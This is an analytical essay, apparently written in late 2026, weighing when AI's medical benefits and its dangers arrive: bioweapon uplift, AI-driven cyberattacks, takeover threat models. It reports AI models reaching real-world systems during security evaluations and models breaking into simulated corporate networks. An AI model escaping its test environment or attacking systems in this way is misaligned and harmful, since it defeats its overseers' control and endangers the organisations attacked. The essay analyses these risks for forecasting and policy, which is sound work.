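Amodei had recently been wary of such promises. In August 2026 he wrote on social media that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, that most people thought it deceptive, and that the best way to win over sceptics was to cure cancer. He also accepted that AI companies, including his own, had yet to deliver on their promises (Constantin, 2026). Three months later he made the promise again to investors.

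### How Amodei's dates fare in the test

The table below takes 2027 as the arrival date for powerful AI, as Amodei did when he imagined the country of geniuses.

| Effect | Capability date | Lag | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents take over the internet | 2027 | Close to zero | 2027 |
| Powerful AI seizes control, or people use it for mass destruction | 2027 | Not given | Not given |
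| Cures for most major diseases | 2027 | 5–10 years | 2032–2037 |

Amodei's timeline isn't selective, even though it puts the takeover of the internet five to ten years before the cures. He assumes nearly the same AI ability for both, and dates it to 2027 in each case. The attack could come immediately after that, but the cures would take another five to ten years because they need experiments and trials.

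Amodei could easily have used his timeline selectively. The sceptics of 2016 could argue that the benefits they expected needed only narrow AI, but Amodei ruled that out for the benefits he predicted. He wrote that he had in mind AI doing or directing nearly everything biologists do, not a tool for analysing data. Such a system could also design a pathogen, so anyone who accepts his date for the cures has to take seriously the danger of that happening at about the same time.

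The two forecasts are partly alternatives, which the word "will" in the video obscures. In 2024 Amodei described a world where everything goes right. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk can't give living patients more than a 90% chance of getting these cures by 2036, even before considering medical difficulties. Amodei hasn't endorsed Hubinger's number, but he too describes the good outcome as something people have to achieve. His September statement that AI "could" cure most major diseases fits his views better.

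### A company that sells AI and safety

The test measures only the gap between two dates, so it can't detect an error that shifts both equally. If Anthropic's interests led Amodei to date both the cures and the catastrophe five years too early, the gap would stay the same.

Anthropic has an interest in both forecasts. Its models are more valuable if cures are near. Customers and governments also care more about which company they can trust when danger seems close, and Anthropic presents itself as the careful one. Amodei connected the two in the video, saying that the company that "gets the risks right" would also have the "license to operate" that lets it build the benefits (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). Reece, a blogger, found this the most compelling case for Anthropic's approach he had seen, but suspected that too much gloom would make people distrust every AI company.

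Others have read the warnings as partly commercial. Quartz called the January essay a threat assessment that also worked as a "positioning statement". In the Semafor column *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), Albergotti suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that wants to spend less has a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown that also binds its rivals.

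The motive doesn't fit everything Amodei and Anthropic have done. If Anthropic thought talking about danger would help sell shares, it had little reason to play down the risks in the filing, as Mowshowitz thinks it did. Amodei's hopes for medicine also predate the company. He has written that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up biomedical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he has survived an early-stage cancer. These experiences could bias his predicted dates as much as money could, but they make it less likely that he invented the promise for the share sale. He gave the public much the same date in September as he gave investors in November, so he doesn't seem to have adjusted it for investors.

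Amodei has also said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, which is that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access to its work, but otherwise wanted a slowdown only if the whole industry took part.

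### Would the proposed waits also delay the cures?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he made this idea more specific by proposing a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. He still opposed a general pause, partly because of AI's benefits. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic was also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

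In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimated how much these measures would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, the milestone in that forecast closest to powerful AI.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 4 weeks |
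| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right. But both delays are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

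The waits would delay the cures by no more than they delay powerful AI, and probably by less. Amodei's waiting period restricts the use of a new model for AI research but not for medicine, so biologists could start using it immediately. They would lose only the work they could have done if later models had arrived sooner. A delay of five months is also small compared with a lag of five to ten years, though it would matter a great deal to people who are dying of these diseases. Amodei can therefore support these waits and barely change his date for the cures.

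Investors didn't seem to mind the waits either. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected 14 days to cost the company much.

The waits barely affect the cures because they are short, and critics think they are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

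A slowdown on that scale would also delay the cures. If it delayed powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, Amodei's range for the cures would become 2034 to 2039, and only the first years of that range would fit the promise in the video. If it delayed powerful AI until 2035, the range would start in 2040. Anyone who wanted a slowdown that long and still expected the cures by 2036 would have to argue that weaker AI could find them. Amodei's forecast doesn't support that argument, because it assumes AI that can do nearly all of a biologist's work.

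## Medicine and biological weapons: how long each takes once AI is able

Amodei allows five to ten years between powerful AI and cures for most major diseases. Biology is a good field for checking this lag because the same knowledge can help someone make a medicine or a weapon, and drug companies keep detailed records of how long medicines take to develop. There is much less evidence on weapons, but researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps an untrained person in a laboratory.

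### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think drives the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target without poisoning the patient, and they test the best candidates in cells and animals. Trials in people then have three phases. Phase I checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the drug to patients and is the first real test of whether it helps them. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. If the drug still looks good, the company asks a regulator to approve it.

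Finding a candidate molecule usually takes 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an account by scientists at the biotech company Insilico Medicine. Clinical development takes much longer, with a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so there is no steady trend. IQVIA attributes the long timelines to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials, which grew by three months in 2025 according to the IQVIA Institute.

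These figures are weak evidence of how much AI can shorten the timetable. A drug that finished a ten-year process in 2025 entered its first trial around 2015, when hardly anyone designed drugs with AI.

### Rentosertib, from 2019 to 2030

Insilico's own drug, rentosertib, is a better guide. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring that steadily worsens. The company's AI identified the target, a protein researchers had previously studied mostly in cancer, and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase III trial. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reported the company's timetable for the rest.

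| Date | Step | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | AI identifies the target | |
| About mid-2022 | First tests in people, going by Insilico's figure of 30 months | 2.5 years |
| June 2023 | Phase IIa trial begins | 1 year |
| August 2024 | Last Phase IIa patient finishes | 14 months |
| September 2026 | First Phase III patient | 25 months |
| November 2028 | Last Phase III patient joins | 26 months |
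| December 2029 | First results | 13 months |
| March 2030 | Application to the regulator | 3 months |
| September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well | 6 months |

The whole process would take almost 11 years. Insilico says it now needs 13 months on average to reach a candidate molecule, 17 to 35 months less than usual. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a lot up to that point, but after it "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

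Better AI could shorten some of the steps in the last four years of the timetable. Recruiting patients takes 26 of the 48 months. The last patient to join then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. After that, Insilico allows about a month for the results, three months for the application and six for the regulator's decision. AI could speed up the analysis and the application, but these take only four months. It could save more time on recruitment, since 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics is one patient per site every four months. More sites would help, and so might AI that searches medical records for suitable patients. But even if all 320 joined on the first day, the year of treatment and the regulator's decision would still take a year and a half.

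Researchers could watch patients for less time if they had an early sign that reliably predicted the later result. In the Phase IIa trial, patients whose lungs improved more also tended to have a larger drop in one protein linked to scarring. AI may well find better signs of this kind, but researchers would still have to confirm that a sign predicts how patients are doing a year later, and the first confirmation takes a year.

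Approval in September 2030 also depends on the drug working. In the 12-week Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, the 18 on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlap, and several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, so at least half of the people diagnosed in September 2026 will probably die before the drug's planned approval.

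### How AI-found drugs do in trials

Sources differ on whether any AI-discovered drug has been approved. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that the US regulator, the FDA, doesn't classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them. But Insilico describes its Phase III trial as the world's first for a drug from generative AI. If that is right, no drug from generative AI has completed the usual route to approval.

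More is known about the earlier phases. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules that found the same rate, compared with about half for drugs in general. In Phase II, the AI-designed molecules' success rate fell to about 40%, which ProMarket calls ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same two success rates from the data company PitchBook, which puts the industry's Phase II average at 29%. On that comparison, AI looks helpful in Phase II as well.

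The matching numbers probably come from much the same molecules, so they don't confirm one another. BioSpace adds that AI-focused companies had completed 10 trials, so few that a different result in one of them would change the rate by ten percentage points. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, made a more careful comparison between small companies that used AI and others of the same size, but it also relies on a fairly small group of drugs.

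| | Phase I success | Phase II success | Phase III success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in general | 40–65% | 29% (PitchBook) or about 40% (ProMarket) | |
| AI-discovered drugs, Boston Consulting Group | 80–90% | About 40% | Too few to judge |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, Roland | 75% | Same as similar companies | Too few to judge |

The rough estimates below assume that 60% of drugs succeed in Phase III, whether or not AI found them. Of 100 ordinary molecules that enter Phase I, about 50 pass, 29% of those pass Phase II, and about nine reach approval. With AI's best reported rates, 85% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, about 20 reach approval. With Roland's rates, about 13 do, if 29% is the right Phase II rate for small companies. AI may therefore double the number of drugs that come out of the same number of trials, but it doesn't make any one of those drugs arrive sooner.

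The supply of AI-enabled drugs is also still small. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 in trials. If 9% to 20% of them are approved, that would mean roughly 10 to 25 approvals over many years, whereas 79 new medicines reached patients worldwide in 2025.

Future AI may do better than these programmes. Roland notes that most of them used AI to design a molecule for a target that people had already found. A well-designed molecule can pass a safety test and still not help patients, because its target doesn't affect the disease enough to matter. The record so far therefore mostly measures AI's skill at chemistry. An AI that understood diseases better than today's researchers could pick better targets and raise the Phase II success rate, and Amodei's forecast depends on something like that.

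### What slows an attacker down

Someone making a biological weapon skips the trials and approval that account for most of the delay in medicine. They still need materials, equipment and a place to work, and must get them without attracting attention. They also need laboratory skills, which people usually learn by watching someone else and failing repeatedly, and which written instructions convey badly.

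*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make up for that missing skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

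Four of the 77 people with AI (5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (7%). Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively. AI seemed to help a little along the way. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate's uncertainty ranges from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold gain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

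The result contrasts with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The result also contrasts with Todd's finding that most forecasters had underestimated AI. Forecasters can overestimate what a beginner will do with AI in a laboratory even if they underestimate the information it can provide.

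Hong's trial can't establish how long an attacker would need. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants' task was easier than an attacker's in that they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but harder in that they had only eight weeks and no AI models newer than August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is decent evidence that AI in 2025 couldn't turn beginners into competent virologists within two months, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills the beginners lacked.

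### Where Anthropic draws the line

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities because they can't wait for an attack to find out what their models make possible. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it in a way that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

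Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has passed the lower threshold, so as a precaution it treats the model as if it has. By October, it was treating even Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, the same way, according to its public summaries (Anthropic, 2026).

The higher threshold is a closer call. In June Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short too, because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The same weaknesses would limit an AI looking for cures.

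Anthropic used a beneficial task to help measure the danger. It worked with an outside group that paired five biologists with AI specialists and asked each pair for a plan to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others. If AI lets a general biologist do nearly as well as a specialist, that helps medicine and farming, but it is also what the higher threshold is meant to detect.

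### Working the test

Suppose AI becomes able at the start of 2027 both to begin a promising drug project and to give an attacker the expert help they lack. The drug would take 12.5 years, based on 30 months of preparation and IQVIA's median of 10 years in trials. It would take nearly 11 years on rentosertib's timetable and five at the fast end of Amodei's range. No public record shows how long an attacker would need, so the table's figures of one year and five years are assumptions.

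| Effect | Capability date | Lag | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, median pace in trials | 2027 | 12.5 years | 2039 |
| New drug, rentosertib's pace | 2027 | Nearly 11 years | 2037 |
| New drug, Amodei's fastest pace | 2027 | 5 years | 2032 |
| Attack after short preparation | 2027 | 1 year | 2028 |
| Attack after long preparation | 2027 | 5 years | 2032 |

The attack comes before the drug in every combination except one, where they arrive together. If AI becomes capable of both at the same time, with rentosertib's pace and a slow attacker, the gap is 0 + (5 − 11) = −6 years, so the attack comes six years before the drug.

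Someone who expects the cure soon and the danger far off has to assume that AI gains the two abilities at very different times. If they place the attack 30 years after the drug, AI must become able to help with the attack 36 years after it becomes able to find the drug, in 2063, because the drug takes six years longer to follow from the ability. That date is hard to defend for known weapons, since Anthropic already treats its models as able to give significant help with them. It is not much easier to defend for new weapons, since in 2026 the company found it hard to determine whether its models had reached the threshold for those.

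A government could narrow the gap by speeding up trials, for example by paying for more sites or having reviewers look at results as they come in. That would make cures available sooner without helping an attacker. It would also speed up the vaccines and treatments people would need after an attack.

### Why the danger might still come later

The table is based on the assumption that an attacker can turn AI's help into a weapon within five years. The novices' results are a reason to doubt that for most people. An untrained person might need much longer or never succeed. Someone could reasonably argue that practical skill will remain scarce until robots can do the laboratory work, and that such robots are decades away. But a shortage of laboratory skill would also slow drug research, though less, because drug companies can hire people who have it.

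Safeguards can lengthen the attacker's lag as well. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests, and it restricts some biology research on its most capable public models because the same work could serve medicine or weapons. Vetted scientists can apply for a version with looser limits, so the restrictions needn't delay medicine as much as they delay misuse. With these measures, the company considers the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". But these safeguards cover only Anthropic's own models, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that freely downloadable models are only about eight months behind. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the White House's Action Plan recommended for federally funded laboratories, may stay effective longer because it works whichever model the customer has used.

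An attack may also happen long after it becomes possible. Sick people want medicines as soon as they exist, while very few people want to cause a plague. Suppose an attack becomes possible in 2029 and then has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has happened after *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which doesn't reach 50% until about 2063. A forecaster with these invented numbers could honestly expect a new drug in 2038 and no attack until the 2060s. Yet an attack would have a 17% chance of happening before the drug arrived, and the defences would have to be ready by 2029.

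### Benefits that came from narrow AI

The best reason to expect some benefits early is that AI has already delivered some. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind and its partners opened a free database of predictions in 2021, and a year later it held more than 200 million. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

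The lag was short because scientists benefited first. A biologist can check a predicted protein shape with an experiment and doesn't need a regulator's permission to use it. AlphaFold's benefits also came without most of the dangers people fear from more general systems. Insilico likewise found rentosertib with specialised tools, years before today's most capable models existed. But narrow tools can also be risky, because methods for designing useful proteins could help someone design harmful ones.

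Ruth could therefore say that the benefits she expects need only narrow AI. That would be a good answer for faster research, but a weaker one for cancer cures by 2032. At the median pace, a drug approved in 2032 entered its first trial in about 2022, so any AI that helped find it is already old. Anyone can look up which drugs were in trials then and judge whether they include cures for most cancers. If Ruth is counting on better AI to find drugs that nobody has thought of yet, those drugs have less than six years to complete a process that will have taken rentosertib nearly 11 years.

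## "AI as normal technology" and the test of software security

Clinical trials delay AI's medical benefits but don't delay an attack. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nearly all of AI's large effects, including the harmful ones, will face long delays. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades and that people can stay in control of it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

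### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that forecasts of AI often treat as one. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn the method into products. Finally, people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the example of a product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it.

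Building a product takes a long time when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they needed more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash while learning. A product can also do well in tests and then fail in use. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a sepsis-detection tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

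How quickly a technology is adopted depends on how quickly organisations can change. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

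"AI as normal technology" applies the same reasoning to risks, because it sees both benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions should fail while it can still do little harm. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

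This timeline isn't selective. Suppose AI gains some general ability in 2027 and organisations take 30 years to adopt it widely. The large productivity gains then arrive around 2057, and so do the accidents that only widespread use can cause. Ruth can't cite the essay to support her dates, because cures by 2032 would require hospitals and regulators to move much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

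The essay is hard to check, though, because it gives no year for AI's large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to put probabilities on catastrophes, since they think nobody has the data to estimate them. A median is little help to a planner deciding whether to prepare for the possibility that large effects arrive unusually early.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

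The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that AI would start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Even in cautious professions, people have adopted AI without waiting for their institutions. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan right away. The group cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

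These figures count everyone who uses AI, while the essay's 0.5–3.5% measures how much they use it, so both could be right. The AI Futures Project argues that hours are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but a doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still works in much the same hospital as before, and the big gains from electricity came only after owners had rebuilt their factories.

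The group is more persuasive about who adopts AI first. In its scenario, the most important users are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can use a new model for research almost immediately. If that speeds up their progress, AI could become far more capable while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt the previous version. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic fits this account. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it doesn't cover one of the three users.

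Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a very capable system does little harm until someone deploys it. Events in the summer of 2026 weakened that reply. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they happened during testing and didn't depend on a hospital or factory adopting AI.

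### Preparing for a distant danger

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project compares this to the early debate about Covid. In March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases, while others thought a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have meant preparing too late. The group admits that it chose a case where the worriers were right, but the point would hold even if they had been wrong, because people who don't know whether a danger is real shouldn't plan as if it certainly isn't.

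The group also objects to setting aside a danger because it is far off. It couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when their "normal" period might end. They had compared predicting what comes next to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so the group guessed that they had 50 to 100 years in mind. It argued that people should start preparing now even if they have that long. Today's doctors face resistant bacteria partly because earlier doctors prescribed antibiotics too freely, and people can't afford homes in cities that built too few of them decades ago. The group accepts that early preparations are less likely to work and that planners should therefore discount them, though not to zero.

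This criticism only partly fits. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now on measures that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures. But Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for superintelligence yet, and they favour some policies, such as promoting open models, that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. How much this matters depends on how likely superintelligence is to come early, and they decline to estimate that probability.

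### One attacker is enough

Slow adoption of AI is a poor reason to expect misuse to come late. Patients benefit from a medical AI only once their hospital adopts it, so the typical patient waits about as long as the typical hospital does. An attack needs only one attacker, so it can happen as soon as the first attacker adopts AI.

The first criminal group to use AI can start long before most others do. Suppose 1,000 groups would each take ten years on average to start, with the same small chance of starting on any day and no influence on one another. It would take almost seven years for half of them to start, but the first would start in less than four days on average (ten years divided by 1,000).

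This applies to harm that one group can do alone. Fraud large enough to damage a whole economy would need many criminals to adopt AI, which would take longer, although criminals need fewer approvals than legitimate organizations do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the objection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute, they answer the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, but their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

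Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can come out ahead because they have fuller access to their own systems and can search them for flaws first. For years, automated tools have been finding flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download those tools, including criminals, but they came to be used mainly for defence. The early internet is a less comforting precedent, because fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset". They don't expect the change to AI to go smoothly either, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

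Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and adapt to it. They would pay experts to look for flaws in hospitals' systems as well as technology companies' products, and bring AI-assisted testing to organisations that can't manage it alone. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly and track dangerous materials. They prefer this to restricting AI models because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions therefore provide only months of protection, and a society that has relied on them has no other defence when they fail.

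Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses, but the first essay gives reasons to doubt that it will come in time. A hospital that takes decades to adopt AI for its patients is unlikely to adopt it within months to protect its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires. However, a few large software companies can do much of the repair work, and their updates protect everyone who installs them.

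The AI Futures Project adds that the balance between attackers and defenders only matters if the defenders' AI does what they want. Better AI wouldn't protect defenders if both sides' systems had the wrong goals. This objection is more about future systems than today's criminals, so the evidence from 2026 can't settle it.

### The same ability finds flaws for both sides

Software security is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's developers repair it or help a criminal exploit it. Both uses become possible at the same time, so the gap between danger and benefit is the attacker's delay in using the capability minus the defender's.

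That ability improved very quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

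Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test conditions helped the models, which ran without the public versions' safeguards, faced no security team, and got a head start from a setup error. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The result is strong evidence about the capability date but much weaker evidence about the lag, because a real attacker may have to get past both the safeguards and a company's security staff.

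Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives success rates against real software and hardware.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row supports Narayanan and Kapoor because it suggests that the toughest targets still resist attack. The other rows count against them, since success rates at least doubled from one model to the other, and a small hospital's defences are unlikely to be elite.

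### Evidence that favours the essay

Defenders have used AI on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne expected attacks to surge, but experts had not by then seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

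The same had been true in September, when Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. If AI had mostly helped attackers, attacks would probably have risen at least as fast as patches.

But the number of exploited flaws can rise even as the share exploited falls. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people find 20,000 flaws in a year instead of 10,000, and attackers exploit 150 instead of 100. The share exploited falls from 1% to 0.75%, but attackers use 50% more flaws. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the harm either, since criminals can use one flaw once or thousands of times.

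### Evidence that counts against it

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow organisations also applies to defenders, whose slowness helps attackers. According to Martin, David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. One likely reason for the gap is that a hospital, unlike a criminal, has to worry about an AI agent accidentally shutting down its equipment.

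On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This doesn't clearly show that attacks increased overall, because some criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so better basic security might have stopped many of the attacks. But the agency found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs, partly because capable open models are cheap.

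### Who has time to repair

Open models matter because their developers can't reliably enforce safeguards once people have downloaded them. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were six to ten months behind leading models at cyber tasks. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute warned that this figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps that leading models have made since.

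The table below assumes that open models match the December result within four to ten months. Each organisation's repair time is also an assumption.

| Effect | Capability date | Lag | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company repairs its main products | December 2026 | 2 months | February 2027 |
| Attackers get the same ability from an open model | December 2026 | 4–10 months | April–October 2027 |
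| Hospital replaces its old, exposed systems | December 2026 | 3 years | December 2029 |

The software company finishes its repairs two to eight months before the attackers are ready, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but the hospital remains exposed for 26 to 32 months. Whether the same AI brings the benefit or the danger first here depends entirely on how quickly each organisation can make repairs.

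In its response to the December result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital can probably take some systems offline quickly, but installing every fix within hours is harder because it leaves little time to test each one first.

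The agency has also warned of a more serious danger, AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend investing in resilience, but their account of how slowly organisations change gives little reason to think that power grids and hospitals will be ready by then.

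## Critics who expect the danger soon and the cures late

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow organisations to delay most of AI's effects, good and bad, but Colin applies the delays mainly to the good ones. He expects a catastrophe by 2030 and cures in 2060, and the earlier estimates of capability and lag could explain only 13 of the 30 years between them. Some critics of the race to superintelligence make arguments that could help him explain more of that gap, though few of them hold exactly the same view.

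### Why Javorsky doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer

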